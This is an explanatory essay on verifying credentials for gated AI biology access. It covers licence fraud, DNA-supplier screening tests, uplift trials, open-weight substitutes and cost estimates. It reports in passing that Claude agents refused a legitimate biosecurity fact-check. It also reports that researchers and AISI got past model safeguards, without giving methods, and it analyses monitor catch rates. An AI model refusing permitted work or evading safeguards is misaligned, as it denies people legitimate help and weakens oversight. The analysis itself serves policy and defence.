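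An impostor can forge a document, steal a real one or invent an identity. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* also lists fake video, such as a deepfake of the person pictured on a stolen driving licence. It also describes an honest person sending identity documents to a criminal posing as an employer.

AI makes some of these attacks easier, but it weakens some defences more than others. As image generators improve each year, a reviewer who only looks at a picture of a licence will find it harder to spot a fake. AI does much less to weaken a service that looks up the licence number in the issuer's records or checks the digital signature on a passport chip. NIST also requires the service to notify the applicant at a confirmed address, which gives a victim of identity theft a chance to object.

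Ordinary checks on remote job applicants can miss a stolen identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker who was using a stolen American identity. The worker had passed a background check and four video interviews and supplied a photograph altered with AI. A year later a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies.

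Many of these employers probably did less than level 2 requires, so the cases aren't a fair test of good identity proofing. But they matter to an AI company that lets employers vouch for their staff, because a gene therapy company that has unknowingly hired an impostor will confirm that the impostor works there.

The strictest checks are feasible for a small programme. A company can't ask every chatbot user to visit an office, but it could ask the few thousand who want help with the most dangerous topics. It would need partners abroad to run the visits, or foreign scientists would face another barrier.

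### Is the credential genuine?

Licences are the easiest credentials to check. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing runs Nursys, a free website that uses the boards' own information to show whether a US nurse's licence is active and whether a board has disciplined the nurse. State medical boards publish similar records on doctors, and their national federation combines many of them in a single search. The home-repair website that Farronato and colleagues studied also verified licences, so internet companies can do this.

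An official record doesn't always prove that someone is licensed. US clinicians who bill insurers electronically have a National Provider Identifier, a number listed in a public government database, but the government warns that having one doesn't confirm that someone is licensed. A more revealing database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, records malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, but US law limits access to hospitals, licensing boards and certain other bodies.

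All of this helps the company check a dermatologist but not the virologist. Many US universities confirm degrees through the National Student Clearinghouse, which charges a fee. Some other countries have national services, but no register covers every country. The company may have to write to a foreign registrar, get the applicant's consent and wait weeks for an answer. Before that, it has to confirm that the university exists and was allowed to award doctorates when the applicant graduated.

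Laboratory posts are even harder to verify, because nobody keeps a public register of them. A university's staff page may be years out of date, and a private company may not have one. The best check is usually to contact the employer using contact details that the applicant didn't supply. This shows that the post exists, but the person who answers may know little about what the applicant does.

Researchers often offer an ORCID record instead. ORCID is a non-profit that gives each researcher a permanent number, which distinguishes, for example, two scientists called J. Wang. Anyone can register for free and type in a job or degree. Universities can also add entries, and each entry shows its source, so an affiliation the university added is much better evidence than one the researcher typed. The company should make the applicant log in to ORCID, because otherwise an impostor could copy a famous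 virologist's number.

Verifying a university email address shows that the applicant could read messages sent there on the day of the check. Undergraduates, visitors and retired staff may all have such an address, and a thief can take over a real scientist's inbox. The check is a reasonable way to filter out casual applicants, but it is weak evidence that an applicant holds a research post.

### Real licences, purchased diplomas

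An accurate register can still mislead the people who rely on it if some of those listed used false documents to get their licences. In January 2023, US investigators launched Operation Nightingale against people who sold false nursing diplomas and transcripts from Florida schools. Buyers used these documents to qualify for the national nursing exam, and those who passed could apply for genuine state licences. *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action* (2023), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), reports that the authorities charged 25 people and that the scheme involved more than 7,600 diplomas and transcripts.

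About 2,800 of the buyers, or 37%, passed the exam, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *37% of nurses in degree scheme passed NCLEX, feds say*. They had paid $10,000 to $15,000, and many already worked in healthcare, for example as nursing assistants.

A second phase followed in September 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale* reports about 7,300 false diplomas in that phase. Some buyers used them to obtain valid licences that let them work in other states without applying again, under an agreement that 43 states had joined.

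The largest case of the second phase ended in June 2026, when Carleen Noreus, who helped run two of the schools, pleaded guilty after a two-week trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty* reports that she was responsible for 2,956 false diplomas between April 2018 and October 2025. About 2,274 of the buyers (77%) passed the exam. Across her case and the first phase, roughly 5,000 people passed without the required training.

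Prosecutors have pursued the sellers for years, convicting 30 people in the first phase and charging 13 in the second by June 2026. VA OIG's *Three Defendants Sentenced in Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme* lists prison terms of 33 to 78 months from the first phase. The trade extended beyond Florida schools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Selling Fraudulent Nursing Diplomas, Transcripts, and Nursing Licenses* reports a 21-month sentence for the seller.

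An AI company that looked up one of these nurses would have found a genuine, active licence. The fraud happened earlier, when a school authorised to issue diplomas sold them. *Nurse Fraud Crackdown Shows Risk to Hospitals* suggests one warning sign for employers, an unexplained gap between the date on the diploma and the date the nurse passed the exam. An AI company could check for that too, but only if it asked for the diploma as well as the licence.

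The nursing exam stopped most of the first group of buyers. A gate that accepted a doctorate would lack that protection, because people with doctorates don't usually sit a national exam afterwards. If a corrupt university sold 100 doctorates in microbiology, the gate could admit all 100 buyers. The Florida prices suggest that getting a credential fraudulently costs roughly $10,000 to $15,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not a state or a well-funded group.

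### Does the credential belong to the applicant?

Some impostors use the name of someone who earned the diploma they lack. Leticia Gallarzo worked at a Michigan nursing home from August 2022 to May 2023 under the identity of a real registered nurse. In January 2026 a judge sentenced her to 75 months in prison, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced. While awaiting sentence, she had left the state and worked near Chicago as a physician's assistant, using another person's licence, according to the Associated Press (2026). The authorities caught her near Los Angeles, where she was working as a nurse again.

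In Arkansas, Alicia Flanagan worked at two healthcare facilities with the credentials of a Virginia nurse whose first name was also Alicia. *Fake Nurse Gets 6 Years In Prison After Using Stolen License* (2026) reports that the real nurse did not know. A search of the register would have shown the real nurse's licence as valid.

Online registers usually show a name, a licence number and a status, but no photograph. The company therefore has to compare the register entry with the identity it has already checked, using the full name and, if the licensing board will confirm it, the date of birth. This works badly for people with common names and for those who took a spouse's name after they qualified. Stricter matching stops more impostors from using a namesake's licence but delays more honest applicants.

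The company could also contact the credential's owner through the licensing board or university. If the Virginia nurse had received a letter saying that someone had used her licence to apply for access to an AI model, she could have replied that it wasn't her. This check costs little and needs no new technology. It fails only if the owner is part of the fraud, doesn't read the letter or has moved.

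Some impostors invent a credential instead of stealing one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indiana Woman Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* (2026) describes Christine Reese, who falsely claimed to have a psychologist's licence and a doctorate. A search for her name should have found neither. Checking registers is worth doing because it will catch people who invent credentials, but an access system must also deal with people who claim somebody else's.

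### Is it still valid, and who is using it?

Licensing boards record when a licence expires or when they suspend it, and the Nursys database can automatically alert an employer when a nurse's status changes. A doctorate never expires, so a virologist can still cite it as a credential after leaving science. If the virologist leaves a job, the AI company won't know unless it asks or the employer reports it.

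How long people keep access after leaving a job depends on how often the company rechecks their employment. If it checks once a year and people leave at random times, they keep access for six months on average. With weekly checks, the average drops to three or four days. An automatic feed from the employer's staff directory could cut it to hours, though few small laboratories would set one up. OpenAI relies on its customers to report changes.

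Even if the virologist's identity and credentials are genuine and current, someone else may be using the account. NIST requires a service to link a login method to the person whose identity it has checked, and encourages users to have at least two such methods. A physical security key or a login stored on a phone is much harder to steal remotely than a password. But it proves only that someone with the device, and usually a PIN or fingerprint, started the session, so the virologist can still log in and hand the laptop to a colleague.

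A lot of account sharing is innocent. Six people in a laboratory may share one account because their grant covers only one subscription, and the AI company's records will then attribute everything to the person who applied. Cheap extra accounts would prevent more of this sharing than threats. Selling access is a different problem, and the reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case shows how persistent a seller can be.

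It is harder to tell who is using an account when software can use it too. An AI agent may work overnight under the virologist's account with nobody at the keyboard. The company can require a person to approve the riskiest steps, but it can't require a face check at every step.

The company could instead ask for a new face check only when something looks wrong, such as when one account is active in two countries or a plant scientist starts asking about bird flu. Suppose a programme has 5,000 honest users and the face check wrongly rejects 1% of them. Checking everybody each week would lock out about 50 people a week. Checking only the 2% of accounts that looked unusual would lock out about one person a week. This approach would miss a thief who behaved like the account's owner, so random checks on a small number of other accounts would still be worthwhile.

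### A test of DNA suppliers

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have faced the problem of checking customers for much longer than AI companies have. They screen orders for dangerous sequences and judge whether the customer has a legitimate use for them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies these as the two main parts of screening. It also reports that a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006.

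In late 2023, with the FBI's approval, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 DNA suppliers. Esvelt (2024), the biologist who led the team, described the results to a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The customer named on the orders had a false name, no connection to influenza research, and a supposed employer that did no laboratory work. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped the DNA.

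Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) adds that there was no laboratory at the delivery address and that only one supplier noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof. Everything the team and the suppliers did was legal.

The result is alarming. Suppliers didn't need a database or a face scan to wonder why an organisation without a laboratory wanted viral DNA, so most of them evidently didn't ask basic questions. However, the researchers had lightly disguised their orders, and a supplier that looks closely at a customer only when a sequence raises an alarm may never have checked them. The test therefore shows that the whole system failed, but not how well a thorough customer check would have worked. It also reflects practices in October 2023, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, and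 suppliers may have improved since.

A better experiment would vary the customer and the sequence separately. EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium, planned such an experiment for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes orders from customers with different attributes for sequences with different levels of risk. AI companies could run a similar test on their own programmes by hiring people to apply under false pretences and counting how many get in.

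Esvelt reported that suppliers say they don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people but have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Their trade group had asked Congress to regulate them. Their complaint is fair, because a supplier that delays honest customers for a week may lose them to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to check less than it would like. Rival AI companies have a similar reason to approve applicants quickly.

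The US has had guidance on customer screening since 2010, but it isn't binding, according to *Screening State of Play*. A 2024 federal framework went further by telling government-funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar would have the Commerce Department make screening compulsory, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (U.S. Senate), calls such screening a stopgap while the government develops something more comprehensive. The European Commission's biotechnology proposal also includes DNA screening, according to the US advocacy group ARI (2026).

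A duty to screen would stop careless suppliers from winning customers by asking no questions. To address Esvelt's point that suppliers can't tell who is legitimate, someone would also have to keep a list of approved laboratories that suppliers could search. AI companies could use the same list.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to apply the restriction to users it had already admitted, and it disabled both models for everyone.

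The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding minor and disagreed with the order. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut out Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An internet connection reveals roughly where someone is but not their nationality, since a French citizen can live in Boston. Payment cards, work emails and most driving licences don't show nationality either. Anthropic would have needed a passport or something similar from each user. If 200 million people had uploaded one and software had handled 99% of them, staff would still have had to examine two million documents. At five minutes each, that is about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people.

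*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

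Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocked more ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing, quick warnings about serious ways to get around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of the terms it published required it to check users' nationality. The government ended the problem by removing the rule, so it is still unclear whether Anthropic could have enforced it.

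A week after Fable 5 returned, a new privacy policy allowed Anthropic to ask some consumers for a government identity document and a photograph or video of their face. Techzine (2026) reported that the policy didn't cover business accounts, and suggested that Anthropic's motives might include the nationality order and stopping shared accounts. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

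This is weak evidence against a credential gate for biology. Anthropic had to check an enormous number of existing users at once, for a fact it had never recorded. A biology programme has far fewer applicants, and the company can check them before giving them access. But the episode shows the risk of changing the rules later. If a government ordered an AI company to admit only people with a doctorate, and the company had approved its biologists by employer, it might have to suspend all of them while it collected their diplomas. A company can reduce that risk by recording more than it currently needs, though a thief could then steal more personal data.

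### Digitally signed credentials

Much of this checking would be easier if universities and employers issued credentials that a computer could verify. To issue a digital diploma, a university uses a secret key to compute a signature from the diploma's contents, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed even one letter of the name.

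The virologist would keep the diploma in a wallet app on a phone. When the AI company asks for proof of a doctorate, the virologist approves the request with a PIN or fingerprint. The wallet sends the diploma with the university's signature and adds a fresh signature, made with a key that never leaves the phone. A thief who copied the diploma file couldn't produce that second signature. NIST puts signed evidence of this kind in its highest class if the service verifies the signature and traces it to an issuer it trusts.

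The virologist can show the company a doctorate in virology without revealing a date of birth or a grade. The university can sign a scrambled version of each item on the diploma separately, and the wallet then unscrambles only the items the company needs.

The signature on a credential still verifies after its holder changes jobs, so the employer needs a separate way to cancel the credential. The employer could publish a signed list with a numbered place for each credential, and mark the virologist's place when the virologist leaves. The AI company would download the whole list, so the employer wouldn't learn whose credential the company was checking. Or the employer could issue credentials that last one day and renew automatically while the person still works there. A former employee would then lose access within a day, as long as the AI company asked for a new credential daily.

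Protecting users' privacy can make bans harder to enforce. If the virologist shows the same signature to two companies, the companies can use it to link their records, much as they could with a passport number. Issuers can prevent this by giving each wallet a batch of single-use copies of the credential. But the shared lists of banned users that Feldman and colleagues propose only work if companies can recognise the same person. A wallet could give each company a different permanent pseudonym for the virologist. Each company could then recognise someone it had banned, but the pseudonym wouldn't help it warn the others.

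The European Union is building the largest system of this kind. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer at least one free Digital Identity Wallet by the end of December 2026, though nobody has to use one. It also requires them to let authorised issuers check certain facts, including nationality, educational qualifications and professional licences, against public records. A company that wants data from wallets must first register and declare what it intends to ask for.

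In early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, Italy had offered digital driving licences in a national wallet since late 2024, while Germany planned its public launch for January 2027. Banks and certain other private services have about another year before they must accept the wallets. The first documents in the wallets are mostly proofs of identity, and when diplomas are added will depend on how quickly each country connects its universities. Several US states issue digital driving licences, but these don't show whether the holder has a doctorate.

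Even a complete system would not stop some of the frauds described earlier. The Florida nursing schools had permission to issue diplomas, so a digital diploma from one of them would have carried a valid signature. The virologist could still unlock the phone for a colleague. Wallets are much better at stopping forgers and people who steal a namesake's record, and they would save honest applicants weeks of waiting for a registrar. A scientist whose university never joins the system would still have to wait, and AI companies may become less willing to process paper records once most applicants no longer use them.

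## How much misuse would a credential gate prevent?

Even if a company could verify every credential perfectly, a gate wouldn't stop misuse by people who hold the credential or who can get equally good help elsewhere. How much misuse it would prevent depends first on whose chances of success an AI model improves most.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory. Some were randomly assigned access to the leading AI models of the time, with their safeguard classifiers switched off, while the rest had only the internet. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. Their tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known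 genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with individual steps: 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 160%. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

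Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real benefit. The models it tested are also more than a year old. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the newer model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

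### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more with computer-based work than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

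The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Novices' results may improve as people learn to use AI better, or as models do more of the work themselves.

Writing a plan for an attack falls between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with a Claude 4 model without safeguards scored much higher, and wrote plans with fewer critical failures, than those with only the internet.

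Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 20 people with no scientific education planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's open-weight model Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because it was so small and had no comparison group without AI. The one high score also matters more than the typical zero, because an attack would need only one capable attacker.

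### The missing evidence on experts

As of mid-2026, nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists in a real laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because two small groups of experts could differ a lot in experience before either used AI. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts.

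In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with written tasks. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but both gains could have been due to chance. Anthropic later found that biologists with doctorates wrote much better virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone. According to *Section 2* (2026), a summary of the model's system card, the protocols still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model.

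Experts can probably use some answers that novices can't. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found that the model tended to withhold practical details while still giving high-level direction. SecureBio thought this probably makes the model less helpful to novices, but that the high-level direction could still help experienced people find the main obstacles in a project.

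A credential gate prevents more misuse if novices gain more from AI than experts do. Gain here means the number of successful attacks that AI adds, which can differ a lot from the percentage improvement. Take the earlier example of 90 untrained people and 10 trained ones who would misuse a model. Suppose AI raises an untrained person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, and a trained person's from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. AI then adds 0.0027 expected attacks from the untrained group and 0.005 from the trained group. Trained people account for about 65% of the added danger, even though AI raised their chance of success by only half while quadrupling that of untrained people.

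If a better model gave every untrained person a 1 in 1,000 chance, while trained people gained the same as before, the trained group's share would fall to about 5%. The trials can't show which example is closer to the truth, because they measure neither group's chance of completing a real attack.

### Where refused users can go

People whom an AI company turns away can try an open-weight model, much as homeowners who can't find an electrician may do their own wiring. Three of SecureBio's tests allow a rough comparison between GPT-5.5, which only OpenAI controls, and the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested.

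| Test | Score that beats a typical expert | GPT-5.5, tested April 2026 | Best open-weight model, reported November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

On these tests, the best open-weight models roughly caught up in about seven months. The comparison is imprecise because SecureBio and Reflection AI ran the tests separately, and Reflection AI used a newer edition of the pathogen test. AI companies have released stronger closed models since April.

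Estimates from outside biology are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports the research group Epoch AI's estimate of about four months across all subjects.

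These figures don't show how quickly an attacker could switch to another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of releasing open-weight models, distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time a person needs to find a substitute. An attacker has to hear about the new model, find hardware that can run it and learn where it makes mistakes. But an attacker may not need the best model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that software for planning and using tools can let a model do more than it can alone.

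Whether a substitute is available also depends on the task. The tests in the table measure laboratory knowledge, and an open-weight model may now be almost as useful for that as GPT-5.5. They don't measure how well a model predicts the assembly of viral shells, which is what the virologist wanted to know. How much a gate achieves could therefore vary greatly from one question to another.

Open-weight models also refuse less. Reflection AI gave its 13 models 398 high-risk requests from SecureBio's refusal test. Ten refused at most 35.9% of them. The strictest refused 77%, though further training could weaken even its refusals.

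Some people won't need to download anything, because another company's hosted model may have weaker safeguards. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took far more effort than others. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models of mid-2025, despite their safeguards. A credential gate at one company would therefore prevent much more misuse if other companies were about as strict.

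### A simple estimate

The main factors fit into a short calculation. Let *q* be the share of the expected harm from misusing the model that comes from people who truly hold the credential. Let *e* be the chance that someone without it gets past verification, for instance with a bought diploma or a stolen identity. Let *s* be the chance that someone the gate refuses finds an equally good substitute. Compared with giving everyone the model, the gate prevents this share of the harm:

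(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)

Suppose that of every 100 units of expected harm, 10 come from people with the credential (*q* = 0.1). Of the other 90, 18 come from people who get past verification (*e* = 0.2), which leaves 72. Substitutes restore 30% of the 72 (*s* = 0.3), so the gate prevents about 50 units. If *q* is 0.6 instead, with *e* and *s* unchanged, the gate prevents only about 22.

| *e* (gets past verification) | *s* (finds a substitute) | Harm prevented if *q* = 0.1 | Harm prevented if *q* = 0.6 |
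| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 32% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% | 6% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *q*, and it is hard to guess without trials of experts. Most of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases would count towards *q*, if they were misusing the model at all. A company could estimate *e* for ordinary impostors with a test like the one on DNA suppliers. Benchmarks give some idea of *s* for questions with known answers, but much less for difficult design work.

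The three inputs should also be weighted by harm rather than by number of people. Suppose well-funded groups account for half of the danger from people without the credential, and 60% of them get past verification, compared with 5% of everyone else. Then *e* is about 0.33, even if well-funded groups submit very few of the applications. These groups may also find it easiest to run an open-weight model, in which case *s* is higher for the people who pose the most danger.

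The estimate also changes over time. When a company launches a new model, there may be no equal substitute, so *s* is close to zero. If open-weight models match it seven months later, *s* approaches one and the gate stops preventing much. A gate therefore mostly delays misuse of any particular ability. A seven-month delay could be valuable, but mainly if governments use it to improve DNA screening or prepare vaccines.

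The formula compares the gate with open access, but companies already block much of this help for everyone. A gate is more dangerous than a complete block. If credential holders find substitutes as often as other people, a complete block would prevent 70% of the harm in the first example, while the gate would prevent 50%. Replacing the block with a gate would therefore reduce protection by about 20 percentage points, but it would let approved scientists use the help in their work.

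### Finding misuse among fewer users

A gate can also make monitoring more practical. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of people who misuse a model and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 100 of the model's 100 million users misuse it, the monitor flags 99 of them and about 100,000 innocent people. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs about 50,000 hours of staff time.

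Now suppose a gate admits 100,000 people, 10 of them misusers. The same monitor flags about 10 misusers and 100 innocent people, so about 1 in 11 flags identifies a misuser. Investigators could review all of the flags in about 55 hours, and they would have time to spend much longer on each one.

Most of this improvement comes from having fewer users. The gate in the example removes 90% of the misusers but 99.9% of the honest users, most of whom never wanted advanced biology help. Simple registration might reduce the number of users almost as much.

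Project descriptions could help more than diplomas at this stage. If comparing requests with these descriptions cut the rate of wrongful flags from 0.1% to 0.01%, the monitor would flag only about 10 innocent people, and half of the flags would be right.

A 99% catch rate is very optimistic for skilled users. If the monitor caught only half of the 10 misusers, it would miss five people the company had given its strongest model. The company would still have to block dangerous requests from everyone outside the gate.

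### Weighing the lost work

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using a group of Claude agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model Turner tried eventually refused, so Turner checked the paper by hand. Turner has a post at the University of Virginia and about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, so a gate based on research posts would probably have allowed the models to finish the check. It would not help an equally careful reviewer without a post. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents the refusal test that Reflection AI used, notes that there is little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers.

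Suppose 100,000 honest researchers want a restricted model, and each would lose $2,000 worth of work a year without it, even after turning to other tools. Withholding the model from everyone would then cost $200 million a year. A credential gate that rejects 20% of these researchers would cost $40 million a year in lost work, plus $20 million for vetting. By comparison, a pandemic costs $10 trillion.

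The best policy depends on the yearly chance of a pandemic that the model would add if everyone could use it. With *e* at 0.2, the thresholds are:

| *q* | *s* | Open access is best if the added risk is below | Withholding is best if the added risk is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
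| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The gate is the best option when the risk is between the two thresholds. If credential holders account for 10% of the harm, the upper threshold is six times the lower one. If they account for 60%, the thresholds are almost equal, and above about 62% the gate is never the best option. Withholding the model is then best when the risk is high, and open access is best when it is lower.

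So *q* largely determines whether a gate is better than both alternatives, while the availability of substitutes determines whether any restriction is worthwhile. Raising *s* from 0.3 to 0.8 makes both thresholds three and a half times as high, so the higher one is still six times the lower. In practice the thresholds would rise less, because a good substitute also reduces what honest researchers lose.

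The thresholds also depend on the value of the lost work. If each researcher lost work worth $20,000 a year instead of $2,000, the thresholds in the first row would become about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 1,200. Some of that work could prevent pandemics, in which case a restriction would lose some protection as well as money. Nobody knows the added risk from a current model precisely enough to say whether it is above or below these thresholds.

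A company has the most control over how many honest people it turns away. Suppose it accepts other good evidence from researchers who lack the usual credential, and so turns away 5% of honest people instead of 20%. If this doesn't let in more attackers, the gate costs $30 million a year instead of $60 million. It can then be the best option as long as credential holders account for no more than about 81% of the harm.
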